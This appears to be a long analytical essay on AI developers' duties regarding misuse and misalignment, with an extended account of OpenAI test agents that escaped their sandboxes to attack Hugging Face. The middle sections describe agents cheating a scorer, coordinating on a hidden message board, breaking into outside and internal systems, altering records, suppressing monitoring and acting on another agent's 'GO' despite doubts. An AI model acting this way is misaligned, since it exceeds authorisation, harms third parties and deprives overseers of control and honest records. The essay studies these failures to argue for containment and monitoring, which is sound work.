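Suppose 100,000 people ask a model which cleaning products are dangerous to mix because they want to stay safe, and ten ask because they want to hurt someone. The information is already on the bottle, so an answer raises each wrongdoer's chance of success by only one in a thousand. If each successful attack would cause £5 million of harm, the expected harm from answering is £50,000, or 50p for each honest user. The safety information is worth more than that to them, so the model should answer.

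Now suppose 10,000 researchers ask an advanced question about a dangerous virus for legitimate reasons, and one person asks it in order to cause an epidemic. The answer raises that person's chance of success by only one in ten thousand, but the epidemic would cost £100 billion. The expected harm is £10 million, or £1,000 per researcher. Refusing to answer may be justified, but requiring proof of identity is better. If the proof takes each researcher £20 worth of time and has a 50% chance of stopping the attacker, it prevents £5 million of expected harm at a cost of £200,000, and the researchers still get their answers.

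All these figures are invented, and nobody can measure the chance of an epidemic so precisely. The calculation still helps compare precautions, because it counts honest users as well as the harm.

### The duties and what becomes of them after release

These considerations support seven duties. Publishing a model's weights affects each of them differently.

| Duty | Once the weights are public | Main cost to honest users |
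|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Most valuable beforehand, but later tests can support a warning | Later access to new models |
| Refuse dangerous help | The training is in the weights, but others can remove it | Refusals of legitimate requests |
| Monitor use | Possible only on the developer's own service | Less privacy |
| Check identity for risky uses | Possible only on the developer's own service | Less anonymity, and exclusion of people without the right papers |
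| Release in stages | Over, since publication is the last stage | Waiting while others have access |
| Protect the weights | Continues only for versions not yet published | Less access for outside researchers |
| Warn about known dangers | Continues in full | Small, though a careless warning can help attackers |

Developers have to repeat their tests because a new version of a model may be able to help with more severe harms than the last one could. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In June 2026, it reported that one of its models had reached that point. A precaution that would have been excessive for the earlier models may be inadequate for the later one. For the most capable models, Schuett and colleagues also want developers to make a safety case before deployment, a structured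 argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a specific setting. Developers would then at least have to explain why they think their tests are sufficient.

Refusal appeals to a nervous company because critics can see the harm from a bad answer much more easily than the harm from a missing one. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to hurt themselves, it would probably make its model say too little, and parents with a feverish child would be worse off. *Blind Refusal* examines another problem, which is that models refuse to help people get around unjust or absurd rules. A model shouldn't respond to a tenant who wants to challenge a landlord's unlawful ban on visitors as it would to someone planning a burglary.

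A developer can sometimes reduce the burden that refusals place on legitimate users by giving weaker help instead of refusing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had its next-most-capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some topics. A student with an innocent question about computer security would still get an answer, but not from the model most capable of hacking.

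Monitoring catches people who spread a crime over many harmless-looking requests, which refusal can't do. But it may also mean that a company reads what people have told a chatbot about their illnesses, marriages or legal troubles. The duty to prevent misuse can't justify unlimited reading. Software can screen conversations first, so staff read only the ones it flags, and the developer can delete the rest after a short time. An agent that scans other people's networks warrants more intrusive monitoring than a model that helps with homework. Schuett and colleagues want the official guidance to explain how monitoring should account for agents.

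Identity checks burden honest users less than refusal does, provided they can pass them. Under a scheme OpenAI announced in February 2026, individuals can verify their identity to use its models for potentially high-risk cybersecurity work, companies can request access for whole teams, and some researchers can express interest in an invitation-only programme. This suits an employee of a large security firm much better than a self-taught researcher in a country with unreliable identity papers, and a dissident investigating government spyware may have good reason not to give a name. A developer that restricts access should therefore offer more than one way to qualify, and a way to appeal.

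Staged release raises the same problem of who goes first, but both the problem and the benefit are temporary. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. If that is right, a delay is valuable only if defenders use it to repair their systems, so the developer should help them do so as well as delaying release.

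Protecting the weights places almost no burden on ordinary users. An American court has held that merely possessing a legal but dangerous object doesn't make the owner automatically liable when someone takes it and commits a crime with it. The ruling is a reason not to blame a developer for every theft, but it doesn't excuse one that guards its weights badly.

### Publishing weights with the duties in view

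*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguishes releasing a model (making its weights and code available) from deploying it, and criticises SB 1047 for defining neither term. The distinction matters because several duties come with running a service. A developer that only publishes weights has no user accounts to monitor or close, so blaming it for not doing so would be pointless.

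Developers who publish a model's weights give up their later means of preventing misuse. This doesn't reduce what they owe, because they make the choice knowingly. They should therefore do more before release, including testing versions with the safeguards deliberately removed, since strangers will soon make such versions. If a model would be acceptable only with monitoring, its developer shouldn't publish the weights.

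This argument leaves room for publishing capable models. Ramakrishnan suggests that once many models can help with cyberattacks, another open model may help defenders more than attackers. In support, Ramakrishnan cites a statement by the US cybersecurity agency that security experts generally see open security tools as beneficial on balance. That statement concerns conventional software, and Ramakrishnan accepts that AI's effect on attack and defence is still unsettled. The case is much weaker for biological weapons, because having the same model wouldn't let a hospital defend itself against a new virus.

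A developer can warn people about misuse no matter how it released its model. Schuett and colleagues recommend more reporting of both incidents and hazards, so developers would report dangers before anyone is harmed. Suppose a developer learns that a gang is using its published model to send hospitals fake invoices from equipment suppliers. It can't take the model back, but it can tell the hospitals what the invoices look like, give the police what it knows, and alert other developers whose models the gang may try next. If a public warning would also teach other criminals how to copy the scheme, the developer should tell the hospitals privately first and publish the details once they have had time to protect themselves.

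## Misalignment: duties when the model departs from its instructions

A developer accused of failing to prevent misuse can point to the criminal who misused the model, but there is no such person when the model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Hart and Honoré's rule that a later free choice breaks the causal chain doesn't help the developer either, unless the model's own conduct counts as such a choice.

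The argument that precautions hinder a technology's good uses is also weaker for misalignment. Refusing dangerous requests inconveniences honest users, but keeping an experimental model off the internet may slow the developer's work and inconveniences hardly anyone else.

Misalignment can also do harm earlier than misuse, which normally begins once people outside the company have access to a model. A misaligned agent can do damage during testing, before there is any product, customer or deployer. Its victims may have no contract with the developer and no reason to expect harm, so they depend on the developer's precautions. Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was harmed in this way in July 2026.

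### The break-in at Hugging Face

To decide what safeguards its models need before release, OpenAI measures how well they can hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one such test, ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and weren't supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another.

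The trouble started during training in May, when agents discovered that they could leave one another notes in a shared service that supplied software packages, and that they could reach the internet through it. A team inside OpenAI saw signs of both in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to agents leaving these notes. They decided that the test didn't need to stop.

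On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, and the tests resumed. The rebuild also erased the message board, which the leaders of the response didn't know existed.

By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet. Two days later, one of them found publicly exposed login details for Hugging Face accounts. Agents then ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) notes that they also accessed five customer datasets. Agents running on an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and others running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined in.

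Hugging Face detected the intruders with its own AI-assisted monitoring. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI began investigating only after an alert on 19 July. On 20 July it connected its agents to the attack, and it announced this the next day.

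METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request. They found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden answers by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off the answers as legitimately found. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

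This was misalignment by the test that Shah and colleagues proposed, because much of the cause lay in the models' training. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, told to recreate a software package, broke into the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

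OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the public account of the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI itself. The account reflects badly on the company, which makes it more believable, but it may be incomplete. Forlini notes, for example, that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it gave the agents, which might show whether the company had encouraged them to succeed by any means.

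### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records an earlier demand for evidence in the state's existing investigation. All of California's claims about OpenAI's conduct in this part are allegations. OpenAI disputes the suit, and no court had ruled on it by early December.

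The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested models under strict control. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the state also alleges OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry by handing over little except public documents and redacted messages.

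California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. The strength of this claim depends on how we describe the harm. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the exact route, which ran through several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But OpenAI needed to guard against a more general harm, that agents trained to hack would escape their sandboxes and hack somebody. It had seen agents reach the internet without permission six weeks earlier, and METR had warned in May that agents inside the leading companies might start operating without permission. On the facts OpenAI has published, this part of the state's case looks strong.

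OpenAI comes close to conceding the point. It wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a post published the same day it used "should" instead of "could". California and OpenAI disagree about how OpenAI found out. California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, whereas OpenAI says it found out from its own alert of 19 July. In both accounts, the attack was over before OpenAI knew about it.

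The suit has two legal grounds. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and applies most directly to the alleged false assurances. The second is public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. The state argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

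The nuisance claim is less certain, because the known victims are particular organisations and the wider danger is still only a risk. OpenAI has opposed a similar claim before, from Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident who asked a federal court in 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. MLex (2025) quotes OpenAI's reply that public nuisance does not cover "potential and abstract harm that may result from the use of a lawful product". According to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI Inc* (2025), the court found that Hunt lacked standing (a sufficient personal stake to sue) but allowed Hunt to revise the nuisance claim. California has a stronger position than Hunt had because it sues as a public authority and can point to attacks that have already happened, which came from the company's own experiments rather than from anyone's use of a product.

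California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any resulting profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted one violation by both for each misled customer, and there were a million, they would total $5 billion. The orders may matter more than the penalties, since they would govern OpenAI's future conduct.

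OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the company's statement that it has published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps count in its favour, but they came after the attack. The point about other laboratories is a reasonable argument for industry-wide rules, but it is a weak excuse, because a danger known to every competitor is easier to foresee.

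### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

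Human error contributed more to the Claude incidents than to OpenAI's, where the agents had to defeat barriers to get out. Even so, in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had been misaligned and had not simply made an ordinary error like the invoice agent's double payment. Its reason was that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, whereas OpenAI's agents had put great effort into altering the records of what they had done.

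Anthropic was assessing its own models, so outsiders have reason to check its conclusions, but it sensibly distinguished the false briefing the models received from their own readiness to ignore evidence against it. The two causes call for different precautions. Someone should have confirmed that the test network was closed, and the models should be trained to stop and ask when a supposed simulation starts to look real.

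### "The AI did it"

*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." He was responding to the idea that a developer isn't responsible when its agents decide to attack someone without being told to.

The agents were causally responsible in Hart's sense because they carried out the break-in. Like the agent that bought the eggs, they had an assigned task but no duties, and no legal liability of their own.

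Capacity is harder to judge this time, because OpenAI has records of what these agents wrote before they acted. One noted that using the leaked login was "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead. Another called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. A third hesitated to cause "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then carried on when another agent posted "GO". So some agents could identify a reason against the attack, and a few acted on it. But a person who properly understood authorisation wouldn't accept a stranger's message as permission to break into a company. This is evidence that the agents were sensitive to reasons, but far too inconsistently to be blamed as an adult would be.

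The defence fails whether or not the agents had a real capacity to choose. If they didn't, nobody else's free choice came between OpenAI's conduct and the harm. If they did, OpenAI was in the same position as the decorator in *Stansbie v Troman*, who had to lock the door because a thief might choose to walk in. OpenAI built the sandbox to keep the agents in, so it can't disclaim responsibility for their getting out.

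Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reach a similar result in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules, including much of criminal law, depend on what a person intended. Ayres and Balkin think current AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do, so a company might escape such rules by having software do an employee's work. They therefore suggest treating AI programs as risky agents that act on behalf of people, and judging them by objective standards such as reasonable care. In practice, the people and organisations behind the programs would have to meet those standards.

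The attack on Hugging Face shows why this is useful. Nobody at OpenAI intended it, and it would be hard to prove in court that a model intended it. But we can ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care to contain and supervise software it knew could hack, without first settling whether the software can intend anything.

The conclusion holds even if the agents intended what they did, as someone could argue from the way they made plans, divided up the work and hid the evidence. An employer must also supervise staff who have intentions. The comparison with employment raises a harder problem. Employers can often avoid liability for an employee who abandons the job to pursue something unrelated, and OpenAI might say that its agents had done just that. A claim based on OpenAI's own carelessness in training and supervising the agents avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on whether they were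 still doing their job.

California has also barred this defence by statute. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The section doesn't create a duty of care or make anyone strictly liable, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for the cost of rebuilding its servers, OpenAI couldn't plead that the agents had acted on their own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack, or that weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems contributed. The barred argument can sound almost the same as the permitted one about foreseeability, since "the agents acted by themselves" easily becomes "nobody could have predicted what the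 agents would do". But if OpenAI made the second claim, the court could ask about the alarm of 27 June.

California's suit against OpenAI relies on other statutes. In *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, Lansing (2026) quotes the state's argument that its laws against harming and deceiving the public are not new, even though the technology may be.

### Containing, watching and stopping

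Containment comes first because it is the only safeguard that can work even if the model behaves as badly as possible. It is also harder than it looks when many agents are at work. If each agent has a chance *p* of finding a way out, and *n* agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past a barrier, the chance that at least one does is about 70%. OpenAI's agents could also share what they found, so all of them could use one agent's discovery. A developer should therefore assume that any single barrier will fail and put others behind it. OpenAI says its new controls follow this principle, so that breaking into one service will no longer be enough to reach the internet.

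OpenAI had a legitimate reason to run the test without its usual safeguards: it wanted to know what the models could do at their worst. That made containment more important. OpenAI later found that the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Without them, it relied almost entirely on the sandbox.

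Developers must also monitor what their agents do. OpenAI already had software to monitor its models' written reasoning in much of its training and internal use, but didn't run it on these tests. This is hard to justify, since a monitor that only reads the reasoning needn't interfere with what the test measures. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, and the next one may look different.

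Monitoring software is useful only if someone understands what it finds and passes it on. One team at OpenAI knew about the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the crash in July did not. The duty to monitor therefore includes warning people who have the authority to act. Leaving the monitoring to machines alone is also risky. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Boone writes that the state's lawyers point to OpenAI's report in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

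A developer that receives a warning during a test must decide whether to stop. Suppose pausing the test wastes £50,000 of computing time, and a break-in at another company would cost £5 million. By Learned Hand's formula, the developer should pause if the chance of a break-in is above 1%, even if most such alarms are false. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let the test continue. Under the company's new rule for its most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a real improvement because responders are now expected to pause when they are unsure.

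The developer must also be able to stop its agents. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and could read credentials for its security monitoring tool, so any shutdown mechanism must be out of the agents' reach. Two members of Congress cited the attack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their models.

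### Telling people and putting things right

Once a developer knows that its agents have harmed someone, it should tell the victims first. Hugging Face spent days investigating an attacker it couldn't identify, while OpenAI held records that would have explained the incident. OpenAI acted quickly after it made the connection, but it couldn't have told Hugging Face before then. A developer that monitors its agents poorly will therefore also be late to disclose the harm they cause.

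The agents had also got into systems belonging to a customer of another cloud company and a user of a service that OpenAI didn't name, and those owners need to know too. Competitors training similar agents need enough detail to look for the same behaviour. Regulators should hear about every serious loss of control, even if it harmed nobody, since a near miss reveals the same weakness as an accident. The public doesn't need instructions for repeating the attack, or a separate announcement every time an agent opens the wrong file. So the gap between 80 incidents and 27, if California is right about it, doesn't by itself show that OpenAI did wrong. Whether OpenAI was justified depends on what the other incidents were, and the state alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the details.

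A developer's duty to repair harm starts with the victim. Hugging Face had to replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and keep its staff working around the clock because of an experiment it had no part in. OpenAI owes it help with the recovery whether or not a court finds OpenAI negligent, just as Honoré's blameless driver must stop for the injured pedestrian. The case for payment is even stronger because OpenAI missed several warnings.

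The developer must also repair the model, because closing a hole in the sandbox does not make the agents less likely to look for another. OpenAI says it has isolated the research model's weights and is changing how it trains later models. It will reward agents for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping safely, and will teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. This training may not carry over to new situations, so a developer that retrains a model must still contain and monitor it.

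### Whether to build what cannot be contained

Tollon argued that people who can't control a system are obliged not to deploy it. The events at OpenAI suggest that this obligation begins before deployment, because the research model caused damage without anyone deploying it. If training and testing a model can endanger strangers, and no available precaution would reduce the danger to an acceptable level, the developer shouldn't train the model.

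The objection that nobody can tell whether a model is containable until it exists is only partly true, because developers can train a model in stages, test it at each stage, and continue only if their containment has held against the current version. OpenAI had evidence from May that its sandboxes were leaking, and it went on training and testing.

A developer could also say that it needs dangerous models to learn how to control them. This justifies building a model that is somewhat hard to contain, under strong safeguards, but not one that those safeguards are known to be unable to contain. OpenAI also expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. This is a reason to help possible victims prepare, but, as with the poisoned lake, it doesn't excuse adding to the danger.

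The duty should depend on what an escaped model could do. A developer need not abandon a small model that could do little more than send nuisance emails if it escaped. If a model can break into hospitals or power stations, the developer should have to show beforehand that its containment is adequate, and wait if it can't. Waiting delays useful products and costs a great deal of money, but developers can do it. After the attack, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models intended for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind.

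### When preventing one harm makes the other more likely

Making a model better aligned can make it more useful to criminals. In *Misalignment or Misuse? The AGI Alignment Tradeoff* (2025), the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that future AI agents with general intelligence could lead to catastrophe whether or not they are aligned. A misaligned agent may pursue harmful goals of its own, while an aligned one may carry out the harmful goals of whoever controls it.

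They hold that the conflict isn't inevitable, since AI could in principle be aligned without increasing the risk of misuse. But they argue that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly do increase it. To reduce that risk, they recommend robustness against manipulation, control methods that work even if the model is misaligned, and above all good governance.

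OpenAI's plans for its agents illustrate the problem. An agent that sticks to its assigned task and ignores outsiders would have left Hugging Face alone. But if a criminal gang used the same agent, it would carry out break-ins more reliably, and anyone outside the gang would find it harder to talk the agent out of them. The refusal of some agents to join the attack suggests a partial solution, which is to train models to decline seriously harmful work whoever asks for it. However, a model that overrides its instructions on ethical grounds will sometimes be wrong, and its developer may find it harder to correct.

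Safeguards against misuse can also obstruct the response to misalignment. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cyber defence. That is the right kind of remedy, but defenders need such access before an attack.

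The attack arose from a conflict between the two duties. As part of its duty to prevent misuse, OpenAI ran ExploitGym to learn how much harm people could do with its models. To get a realistic answer, it removed safeguards that would have made misaligned behaviour much less likely.

A developer whose duties to prevent misuse and misalignment conflict should first look for precautions that serve both. Strong containment, close monitoring and well-guarded weights protect people from criminals and from the model itself, without making the model more obedient to bad users. If some conflict remains, the developer should prioritize preventing the graver harm, taking into account how likely each harm is. It shouldn't reduce its uncertainty by exposing strangers to a danger they haven't accepted. For example, if OpenAI can't test a model's hacking ability without putting other companies' servers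 at risk, it should postpone the test until it can be run safely, and meanwhile restrict the model as if it were a very capable hacker.

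## Dividing the duties among developers, modifiers, deployers, users and the state

OpenAI trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, ran them, and built the sandbox they escaped from, so most of the responsibility for preventing the attack was clearly OpenAI's. Usually, though, one company trains the model that causes harm, another adapts it and a third deploys it, and each can say with some truth that the harm depended on the others.

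### Many hands

This is the problem of many hands, which also arose in the Therac-25 accidents. The political theorist Dennis Thompson examined it in governments in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, people usually blame whoever is at the top or everybody together. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they acted freely and knowingly.

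Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts that even after we have blamed each official for each mistake, the total can seem small beside the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis. Thompson therefore recommends a forward-looking approach. Investigators should separate individual errors from faults in the organisation's structure, then name particular people to watch that structure and get it changed. If the organisation fails again, everybody will know whose job it was to prevent the failure. These overseers must be independent and know the work well, but the two requirements conflict because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation.

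Companies that share a model also have no common manager who could appoint an overseer, and their knowledge is scattered. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them. A bank that uses a model knows its own business but may never learn of a weakness that a supplier has found and kept secret. Some dangers appear only when one firm's technology interacts with another's. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible to its regulator but also give its suppliers duties that reflect their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

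### Reasons for giving someone a task

These considerations can point to different people. Suppose a chain of pharmacies prints medicine labels in Spanish, using a program that a software company built on a general-purpose model. The model sometimes leaves the English word "once" untranslated in "take once a day". In Spanish, *once* means eleven, so a patient could take eleven tablets. Who should prevent this?

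If we go by causal contribution, the duty to prevent harm should fall on the developer, whose model makes the mistake, or on the software company that put the model into a labelling program. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* (Hedlund, 2022) compares this principle to "polluter pays". The principle needs some adjustment for prevention, because nobody has caused an overdose yet, so we have to ask who is creating the danger.

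The person who knows most about a problem may be a Spanish-speaking assistant in one branch who has noticed a strange label. The assistant can't change the program but can tell someone who can. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, argue that people may be responsible for reporting a problem but not for solving it.

The developer, the software company and the pharmacy chain could each prevent the overdose. Hedlund treats this ability as a minimum requirement, since assigning a task to someone who can't do it is useless. Several candidates often meet this requirement.

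The chain benefits most because it no longer pays translators. That is a good reason to make it pay for a precaution, but it doesn't show that the chain should also carry the precaution out, since people can profit from systems they don't understand. The pharmacists have accepted a role that includes checking labels, but many of them can't read Spanish.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered another criterion in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He thought accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, which often means making whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it. Suppose the software company could insert a fixed list of human-translated dosage phrases for £2,000. Retraining the model would cost the developer £200,000, and paying Spanish speakers to check every label would cost the chain £500,000 a year. The software company is the cheapest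 avoider, and patients would probably get safe labels soonest if it acted.

Used alone, this criterion can be unfair. A patient might avoid the overdose at no cost by asking a friend whether eleven tablets sounds right. But patients didn't create the danger and have little reason to suspect it, so they shouldn't be responsible for preventing it.

The political philosopher David Miller proposed weighing several considerations together to decide which nations should relieve suffering in other countries. A nation may be connected to the people who suffer because it caused their situation, is to blame for it, gained from it, shares a community with them, or is able to help. If these connections all point to one nation, it should act. If they point to different nations, we have to judge which are strongest in that case.

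Brooks objects in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that Miller's theory may let states avoid remedying deprivation that they caused and were to blame for. Similarly, a careless developer could hope that a richer deployer would remedy the harm instead. Companies would also be tempted to weigh the connections in their own favour.

Both problems become smaller if we divide the work into specific jobs and decide separately who should do each job and who should pay for it. The software company should insert the translated phrases because it can do so quickly and cheaply, but the developer should pay if it knew about the fault and hid it. The assistant should report the label. The developer should warn its other customers, since only it knows who they are. The criteria gave conflicting answers about who should prevent the overdose, but there is much less to argue about when we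 ask who should do each of these jobs.

### The rule in the standards profile

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, propose a rule for assigning responsibility task by task. The profile, a voluntary guide published by the University of California, Berkeley, adapts general standards for managing AI risk to developers of the largest models. Under the rule, an organisation should take on a task if it has enough information or capability for constructive action, has the "opportunity to develop capability", or is in a substantially better position than others in the chain. They count this among their minimum expectations and apply it throughout the guide.

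The word "opportunity" matters because a company could otherwise avoid tasks by never hiring anyone able to do them. When nobody can yet handle a danger well, the comparison with others gives the best-placed organisation a reason to start.

Several organisations can qualify for the same task under this rule, which is often useful because a second test may catch what the first missed. But each may also assume that another is doing the work, like Goodin's guard who thought a colleague was searching the corridor, so they need to tell one another what they have and haven't tested. The rule also doesn't settle who should pay, and it places the heaviest demands on the companies that have learned most. Companies that object can ignore the rule, since the profile isn't binding.

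### What modifiers owe

Modifiers can greatly change a model at little expense. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite research on techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. In other research they cite, a team used OpenAI's own interface to covertly train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. Yet they know of surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modifier's changes caused real-world harm. This may be partly because harm is hard to trace to a modification and news reports rarely mention whether anyone had modified the model.

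Williams and colleagues don't want to regulate every modifier. There are thousands, from individuals to multinationals, and Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023 alone. They would regulate modifiers only if their changes raise risk to an unacceptable level, or are likely to, and if duties on the modifier would meaningfully reduce that risk. A law could identify these modifiers by the computing power they use, or by whether they have reason to believe their changes are dangerous. (The EU's AI Act can already reach some modifiers, though its enforcement office expects very few to qualify.)

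Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both developers and modifiers. They also want laws on developers to cover the risks of modification, for instance by requiring safeguards or limits on what customers can change. Developers might respond by forbidding too much, and they can't foresee every modification, so governments should be ready to regulate some modifiers directly.

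This seems sensible for legislators, who have to write one rule for both a student project and a multinational. But a modifier has moral duties whether or not a statute covers it. It knows what data it added and what it wants the model to do, and the developer may know neither. It should read the developer's test results, repeat the relevant tests after its changes, check that the safeguards still work, and tell deployers what it changed. A modifier that works through an interface may be unable to fix a fault, but it can report the fault and stop offering its version.

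### Sound parts in dangerous products

American product liability law covers a similar relationship with the component-parts doctrine, under which a company that supplies a sound part isn't normally liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product. A valve maker needn't study every machine that contains its valves, because the machine's maker knows far more about the machine. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law gives two exceptions. A supplier can be liable if a defect in the part caused the harm. It can also be liable if it was substantially involved in integrating the part into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

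Ng's argument about electric motors follows the same reasoning, and it has some force for models too, because the company that built the labelling program should know more about labels than the model's developer does. But it is harder to judge whether a model is defective than whether a valve is, because a valve has a pressure rating and a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test it against. If a developer sells fine-tuning as a service and its model's safeguards fail after a customer trains it on ordinary, harmless data, the failure looks more like a defective part than a customer's mistake, because the developer invited customers to train the model this way.

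Developers may also help their customers design products, which can bring them under the component parts doctrine's exception for substantial participation. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a claim against Google proceed on this theory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Unlike a valve maker, a developer that runs a closed model also keeps handling requests after the sale. The doctrine is therefore a good reason not to expect developers to design their customers' products, but it gives them little excuse for ignoring dangers they can see on their own computers.

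### A careless diagnosis

Suppose a university uses a developer's interface to retrain a model to recognise a rare autoimmune disease. The training records come from a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease. The university then tests the model on other patients from the same clinic. The model detects 95% of patients with the disease and wrongly flags 5% of those without it, so 95% of the patients it flags have the disease.

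A general hospital starts using the model on patients of whom only one in a thousand has the disease. Out of 100,000 patients, 100 have it, and the model flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 people. The share of flagged patients who have the disease is now

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

One of the other 98% actually has tuberculosis. Her doctor trusts the model and prescribes a drug that suppresses the immune system, and she becomes dangerously ill.

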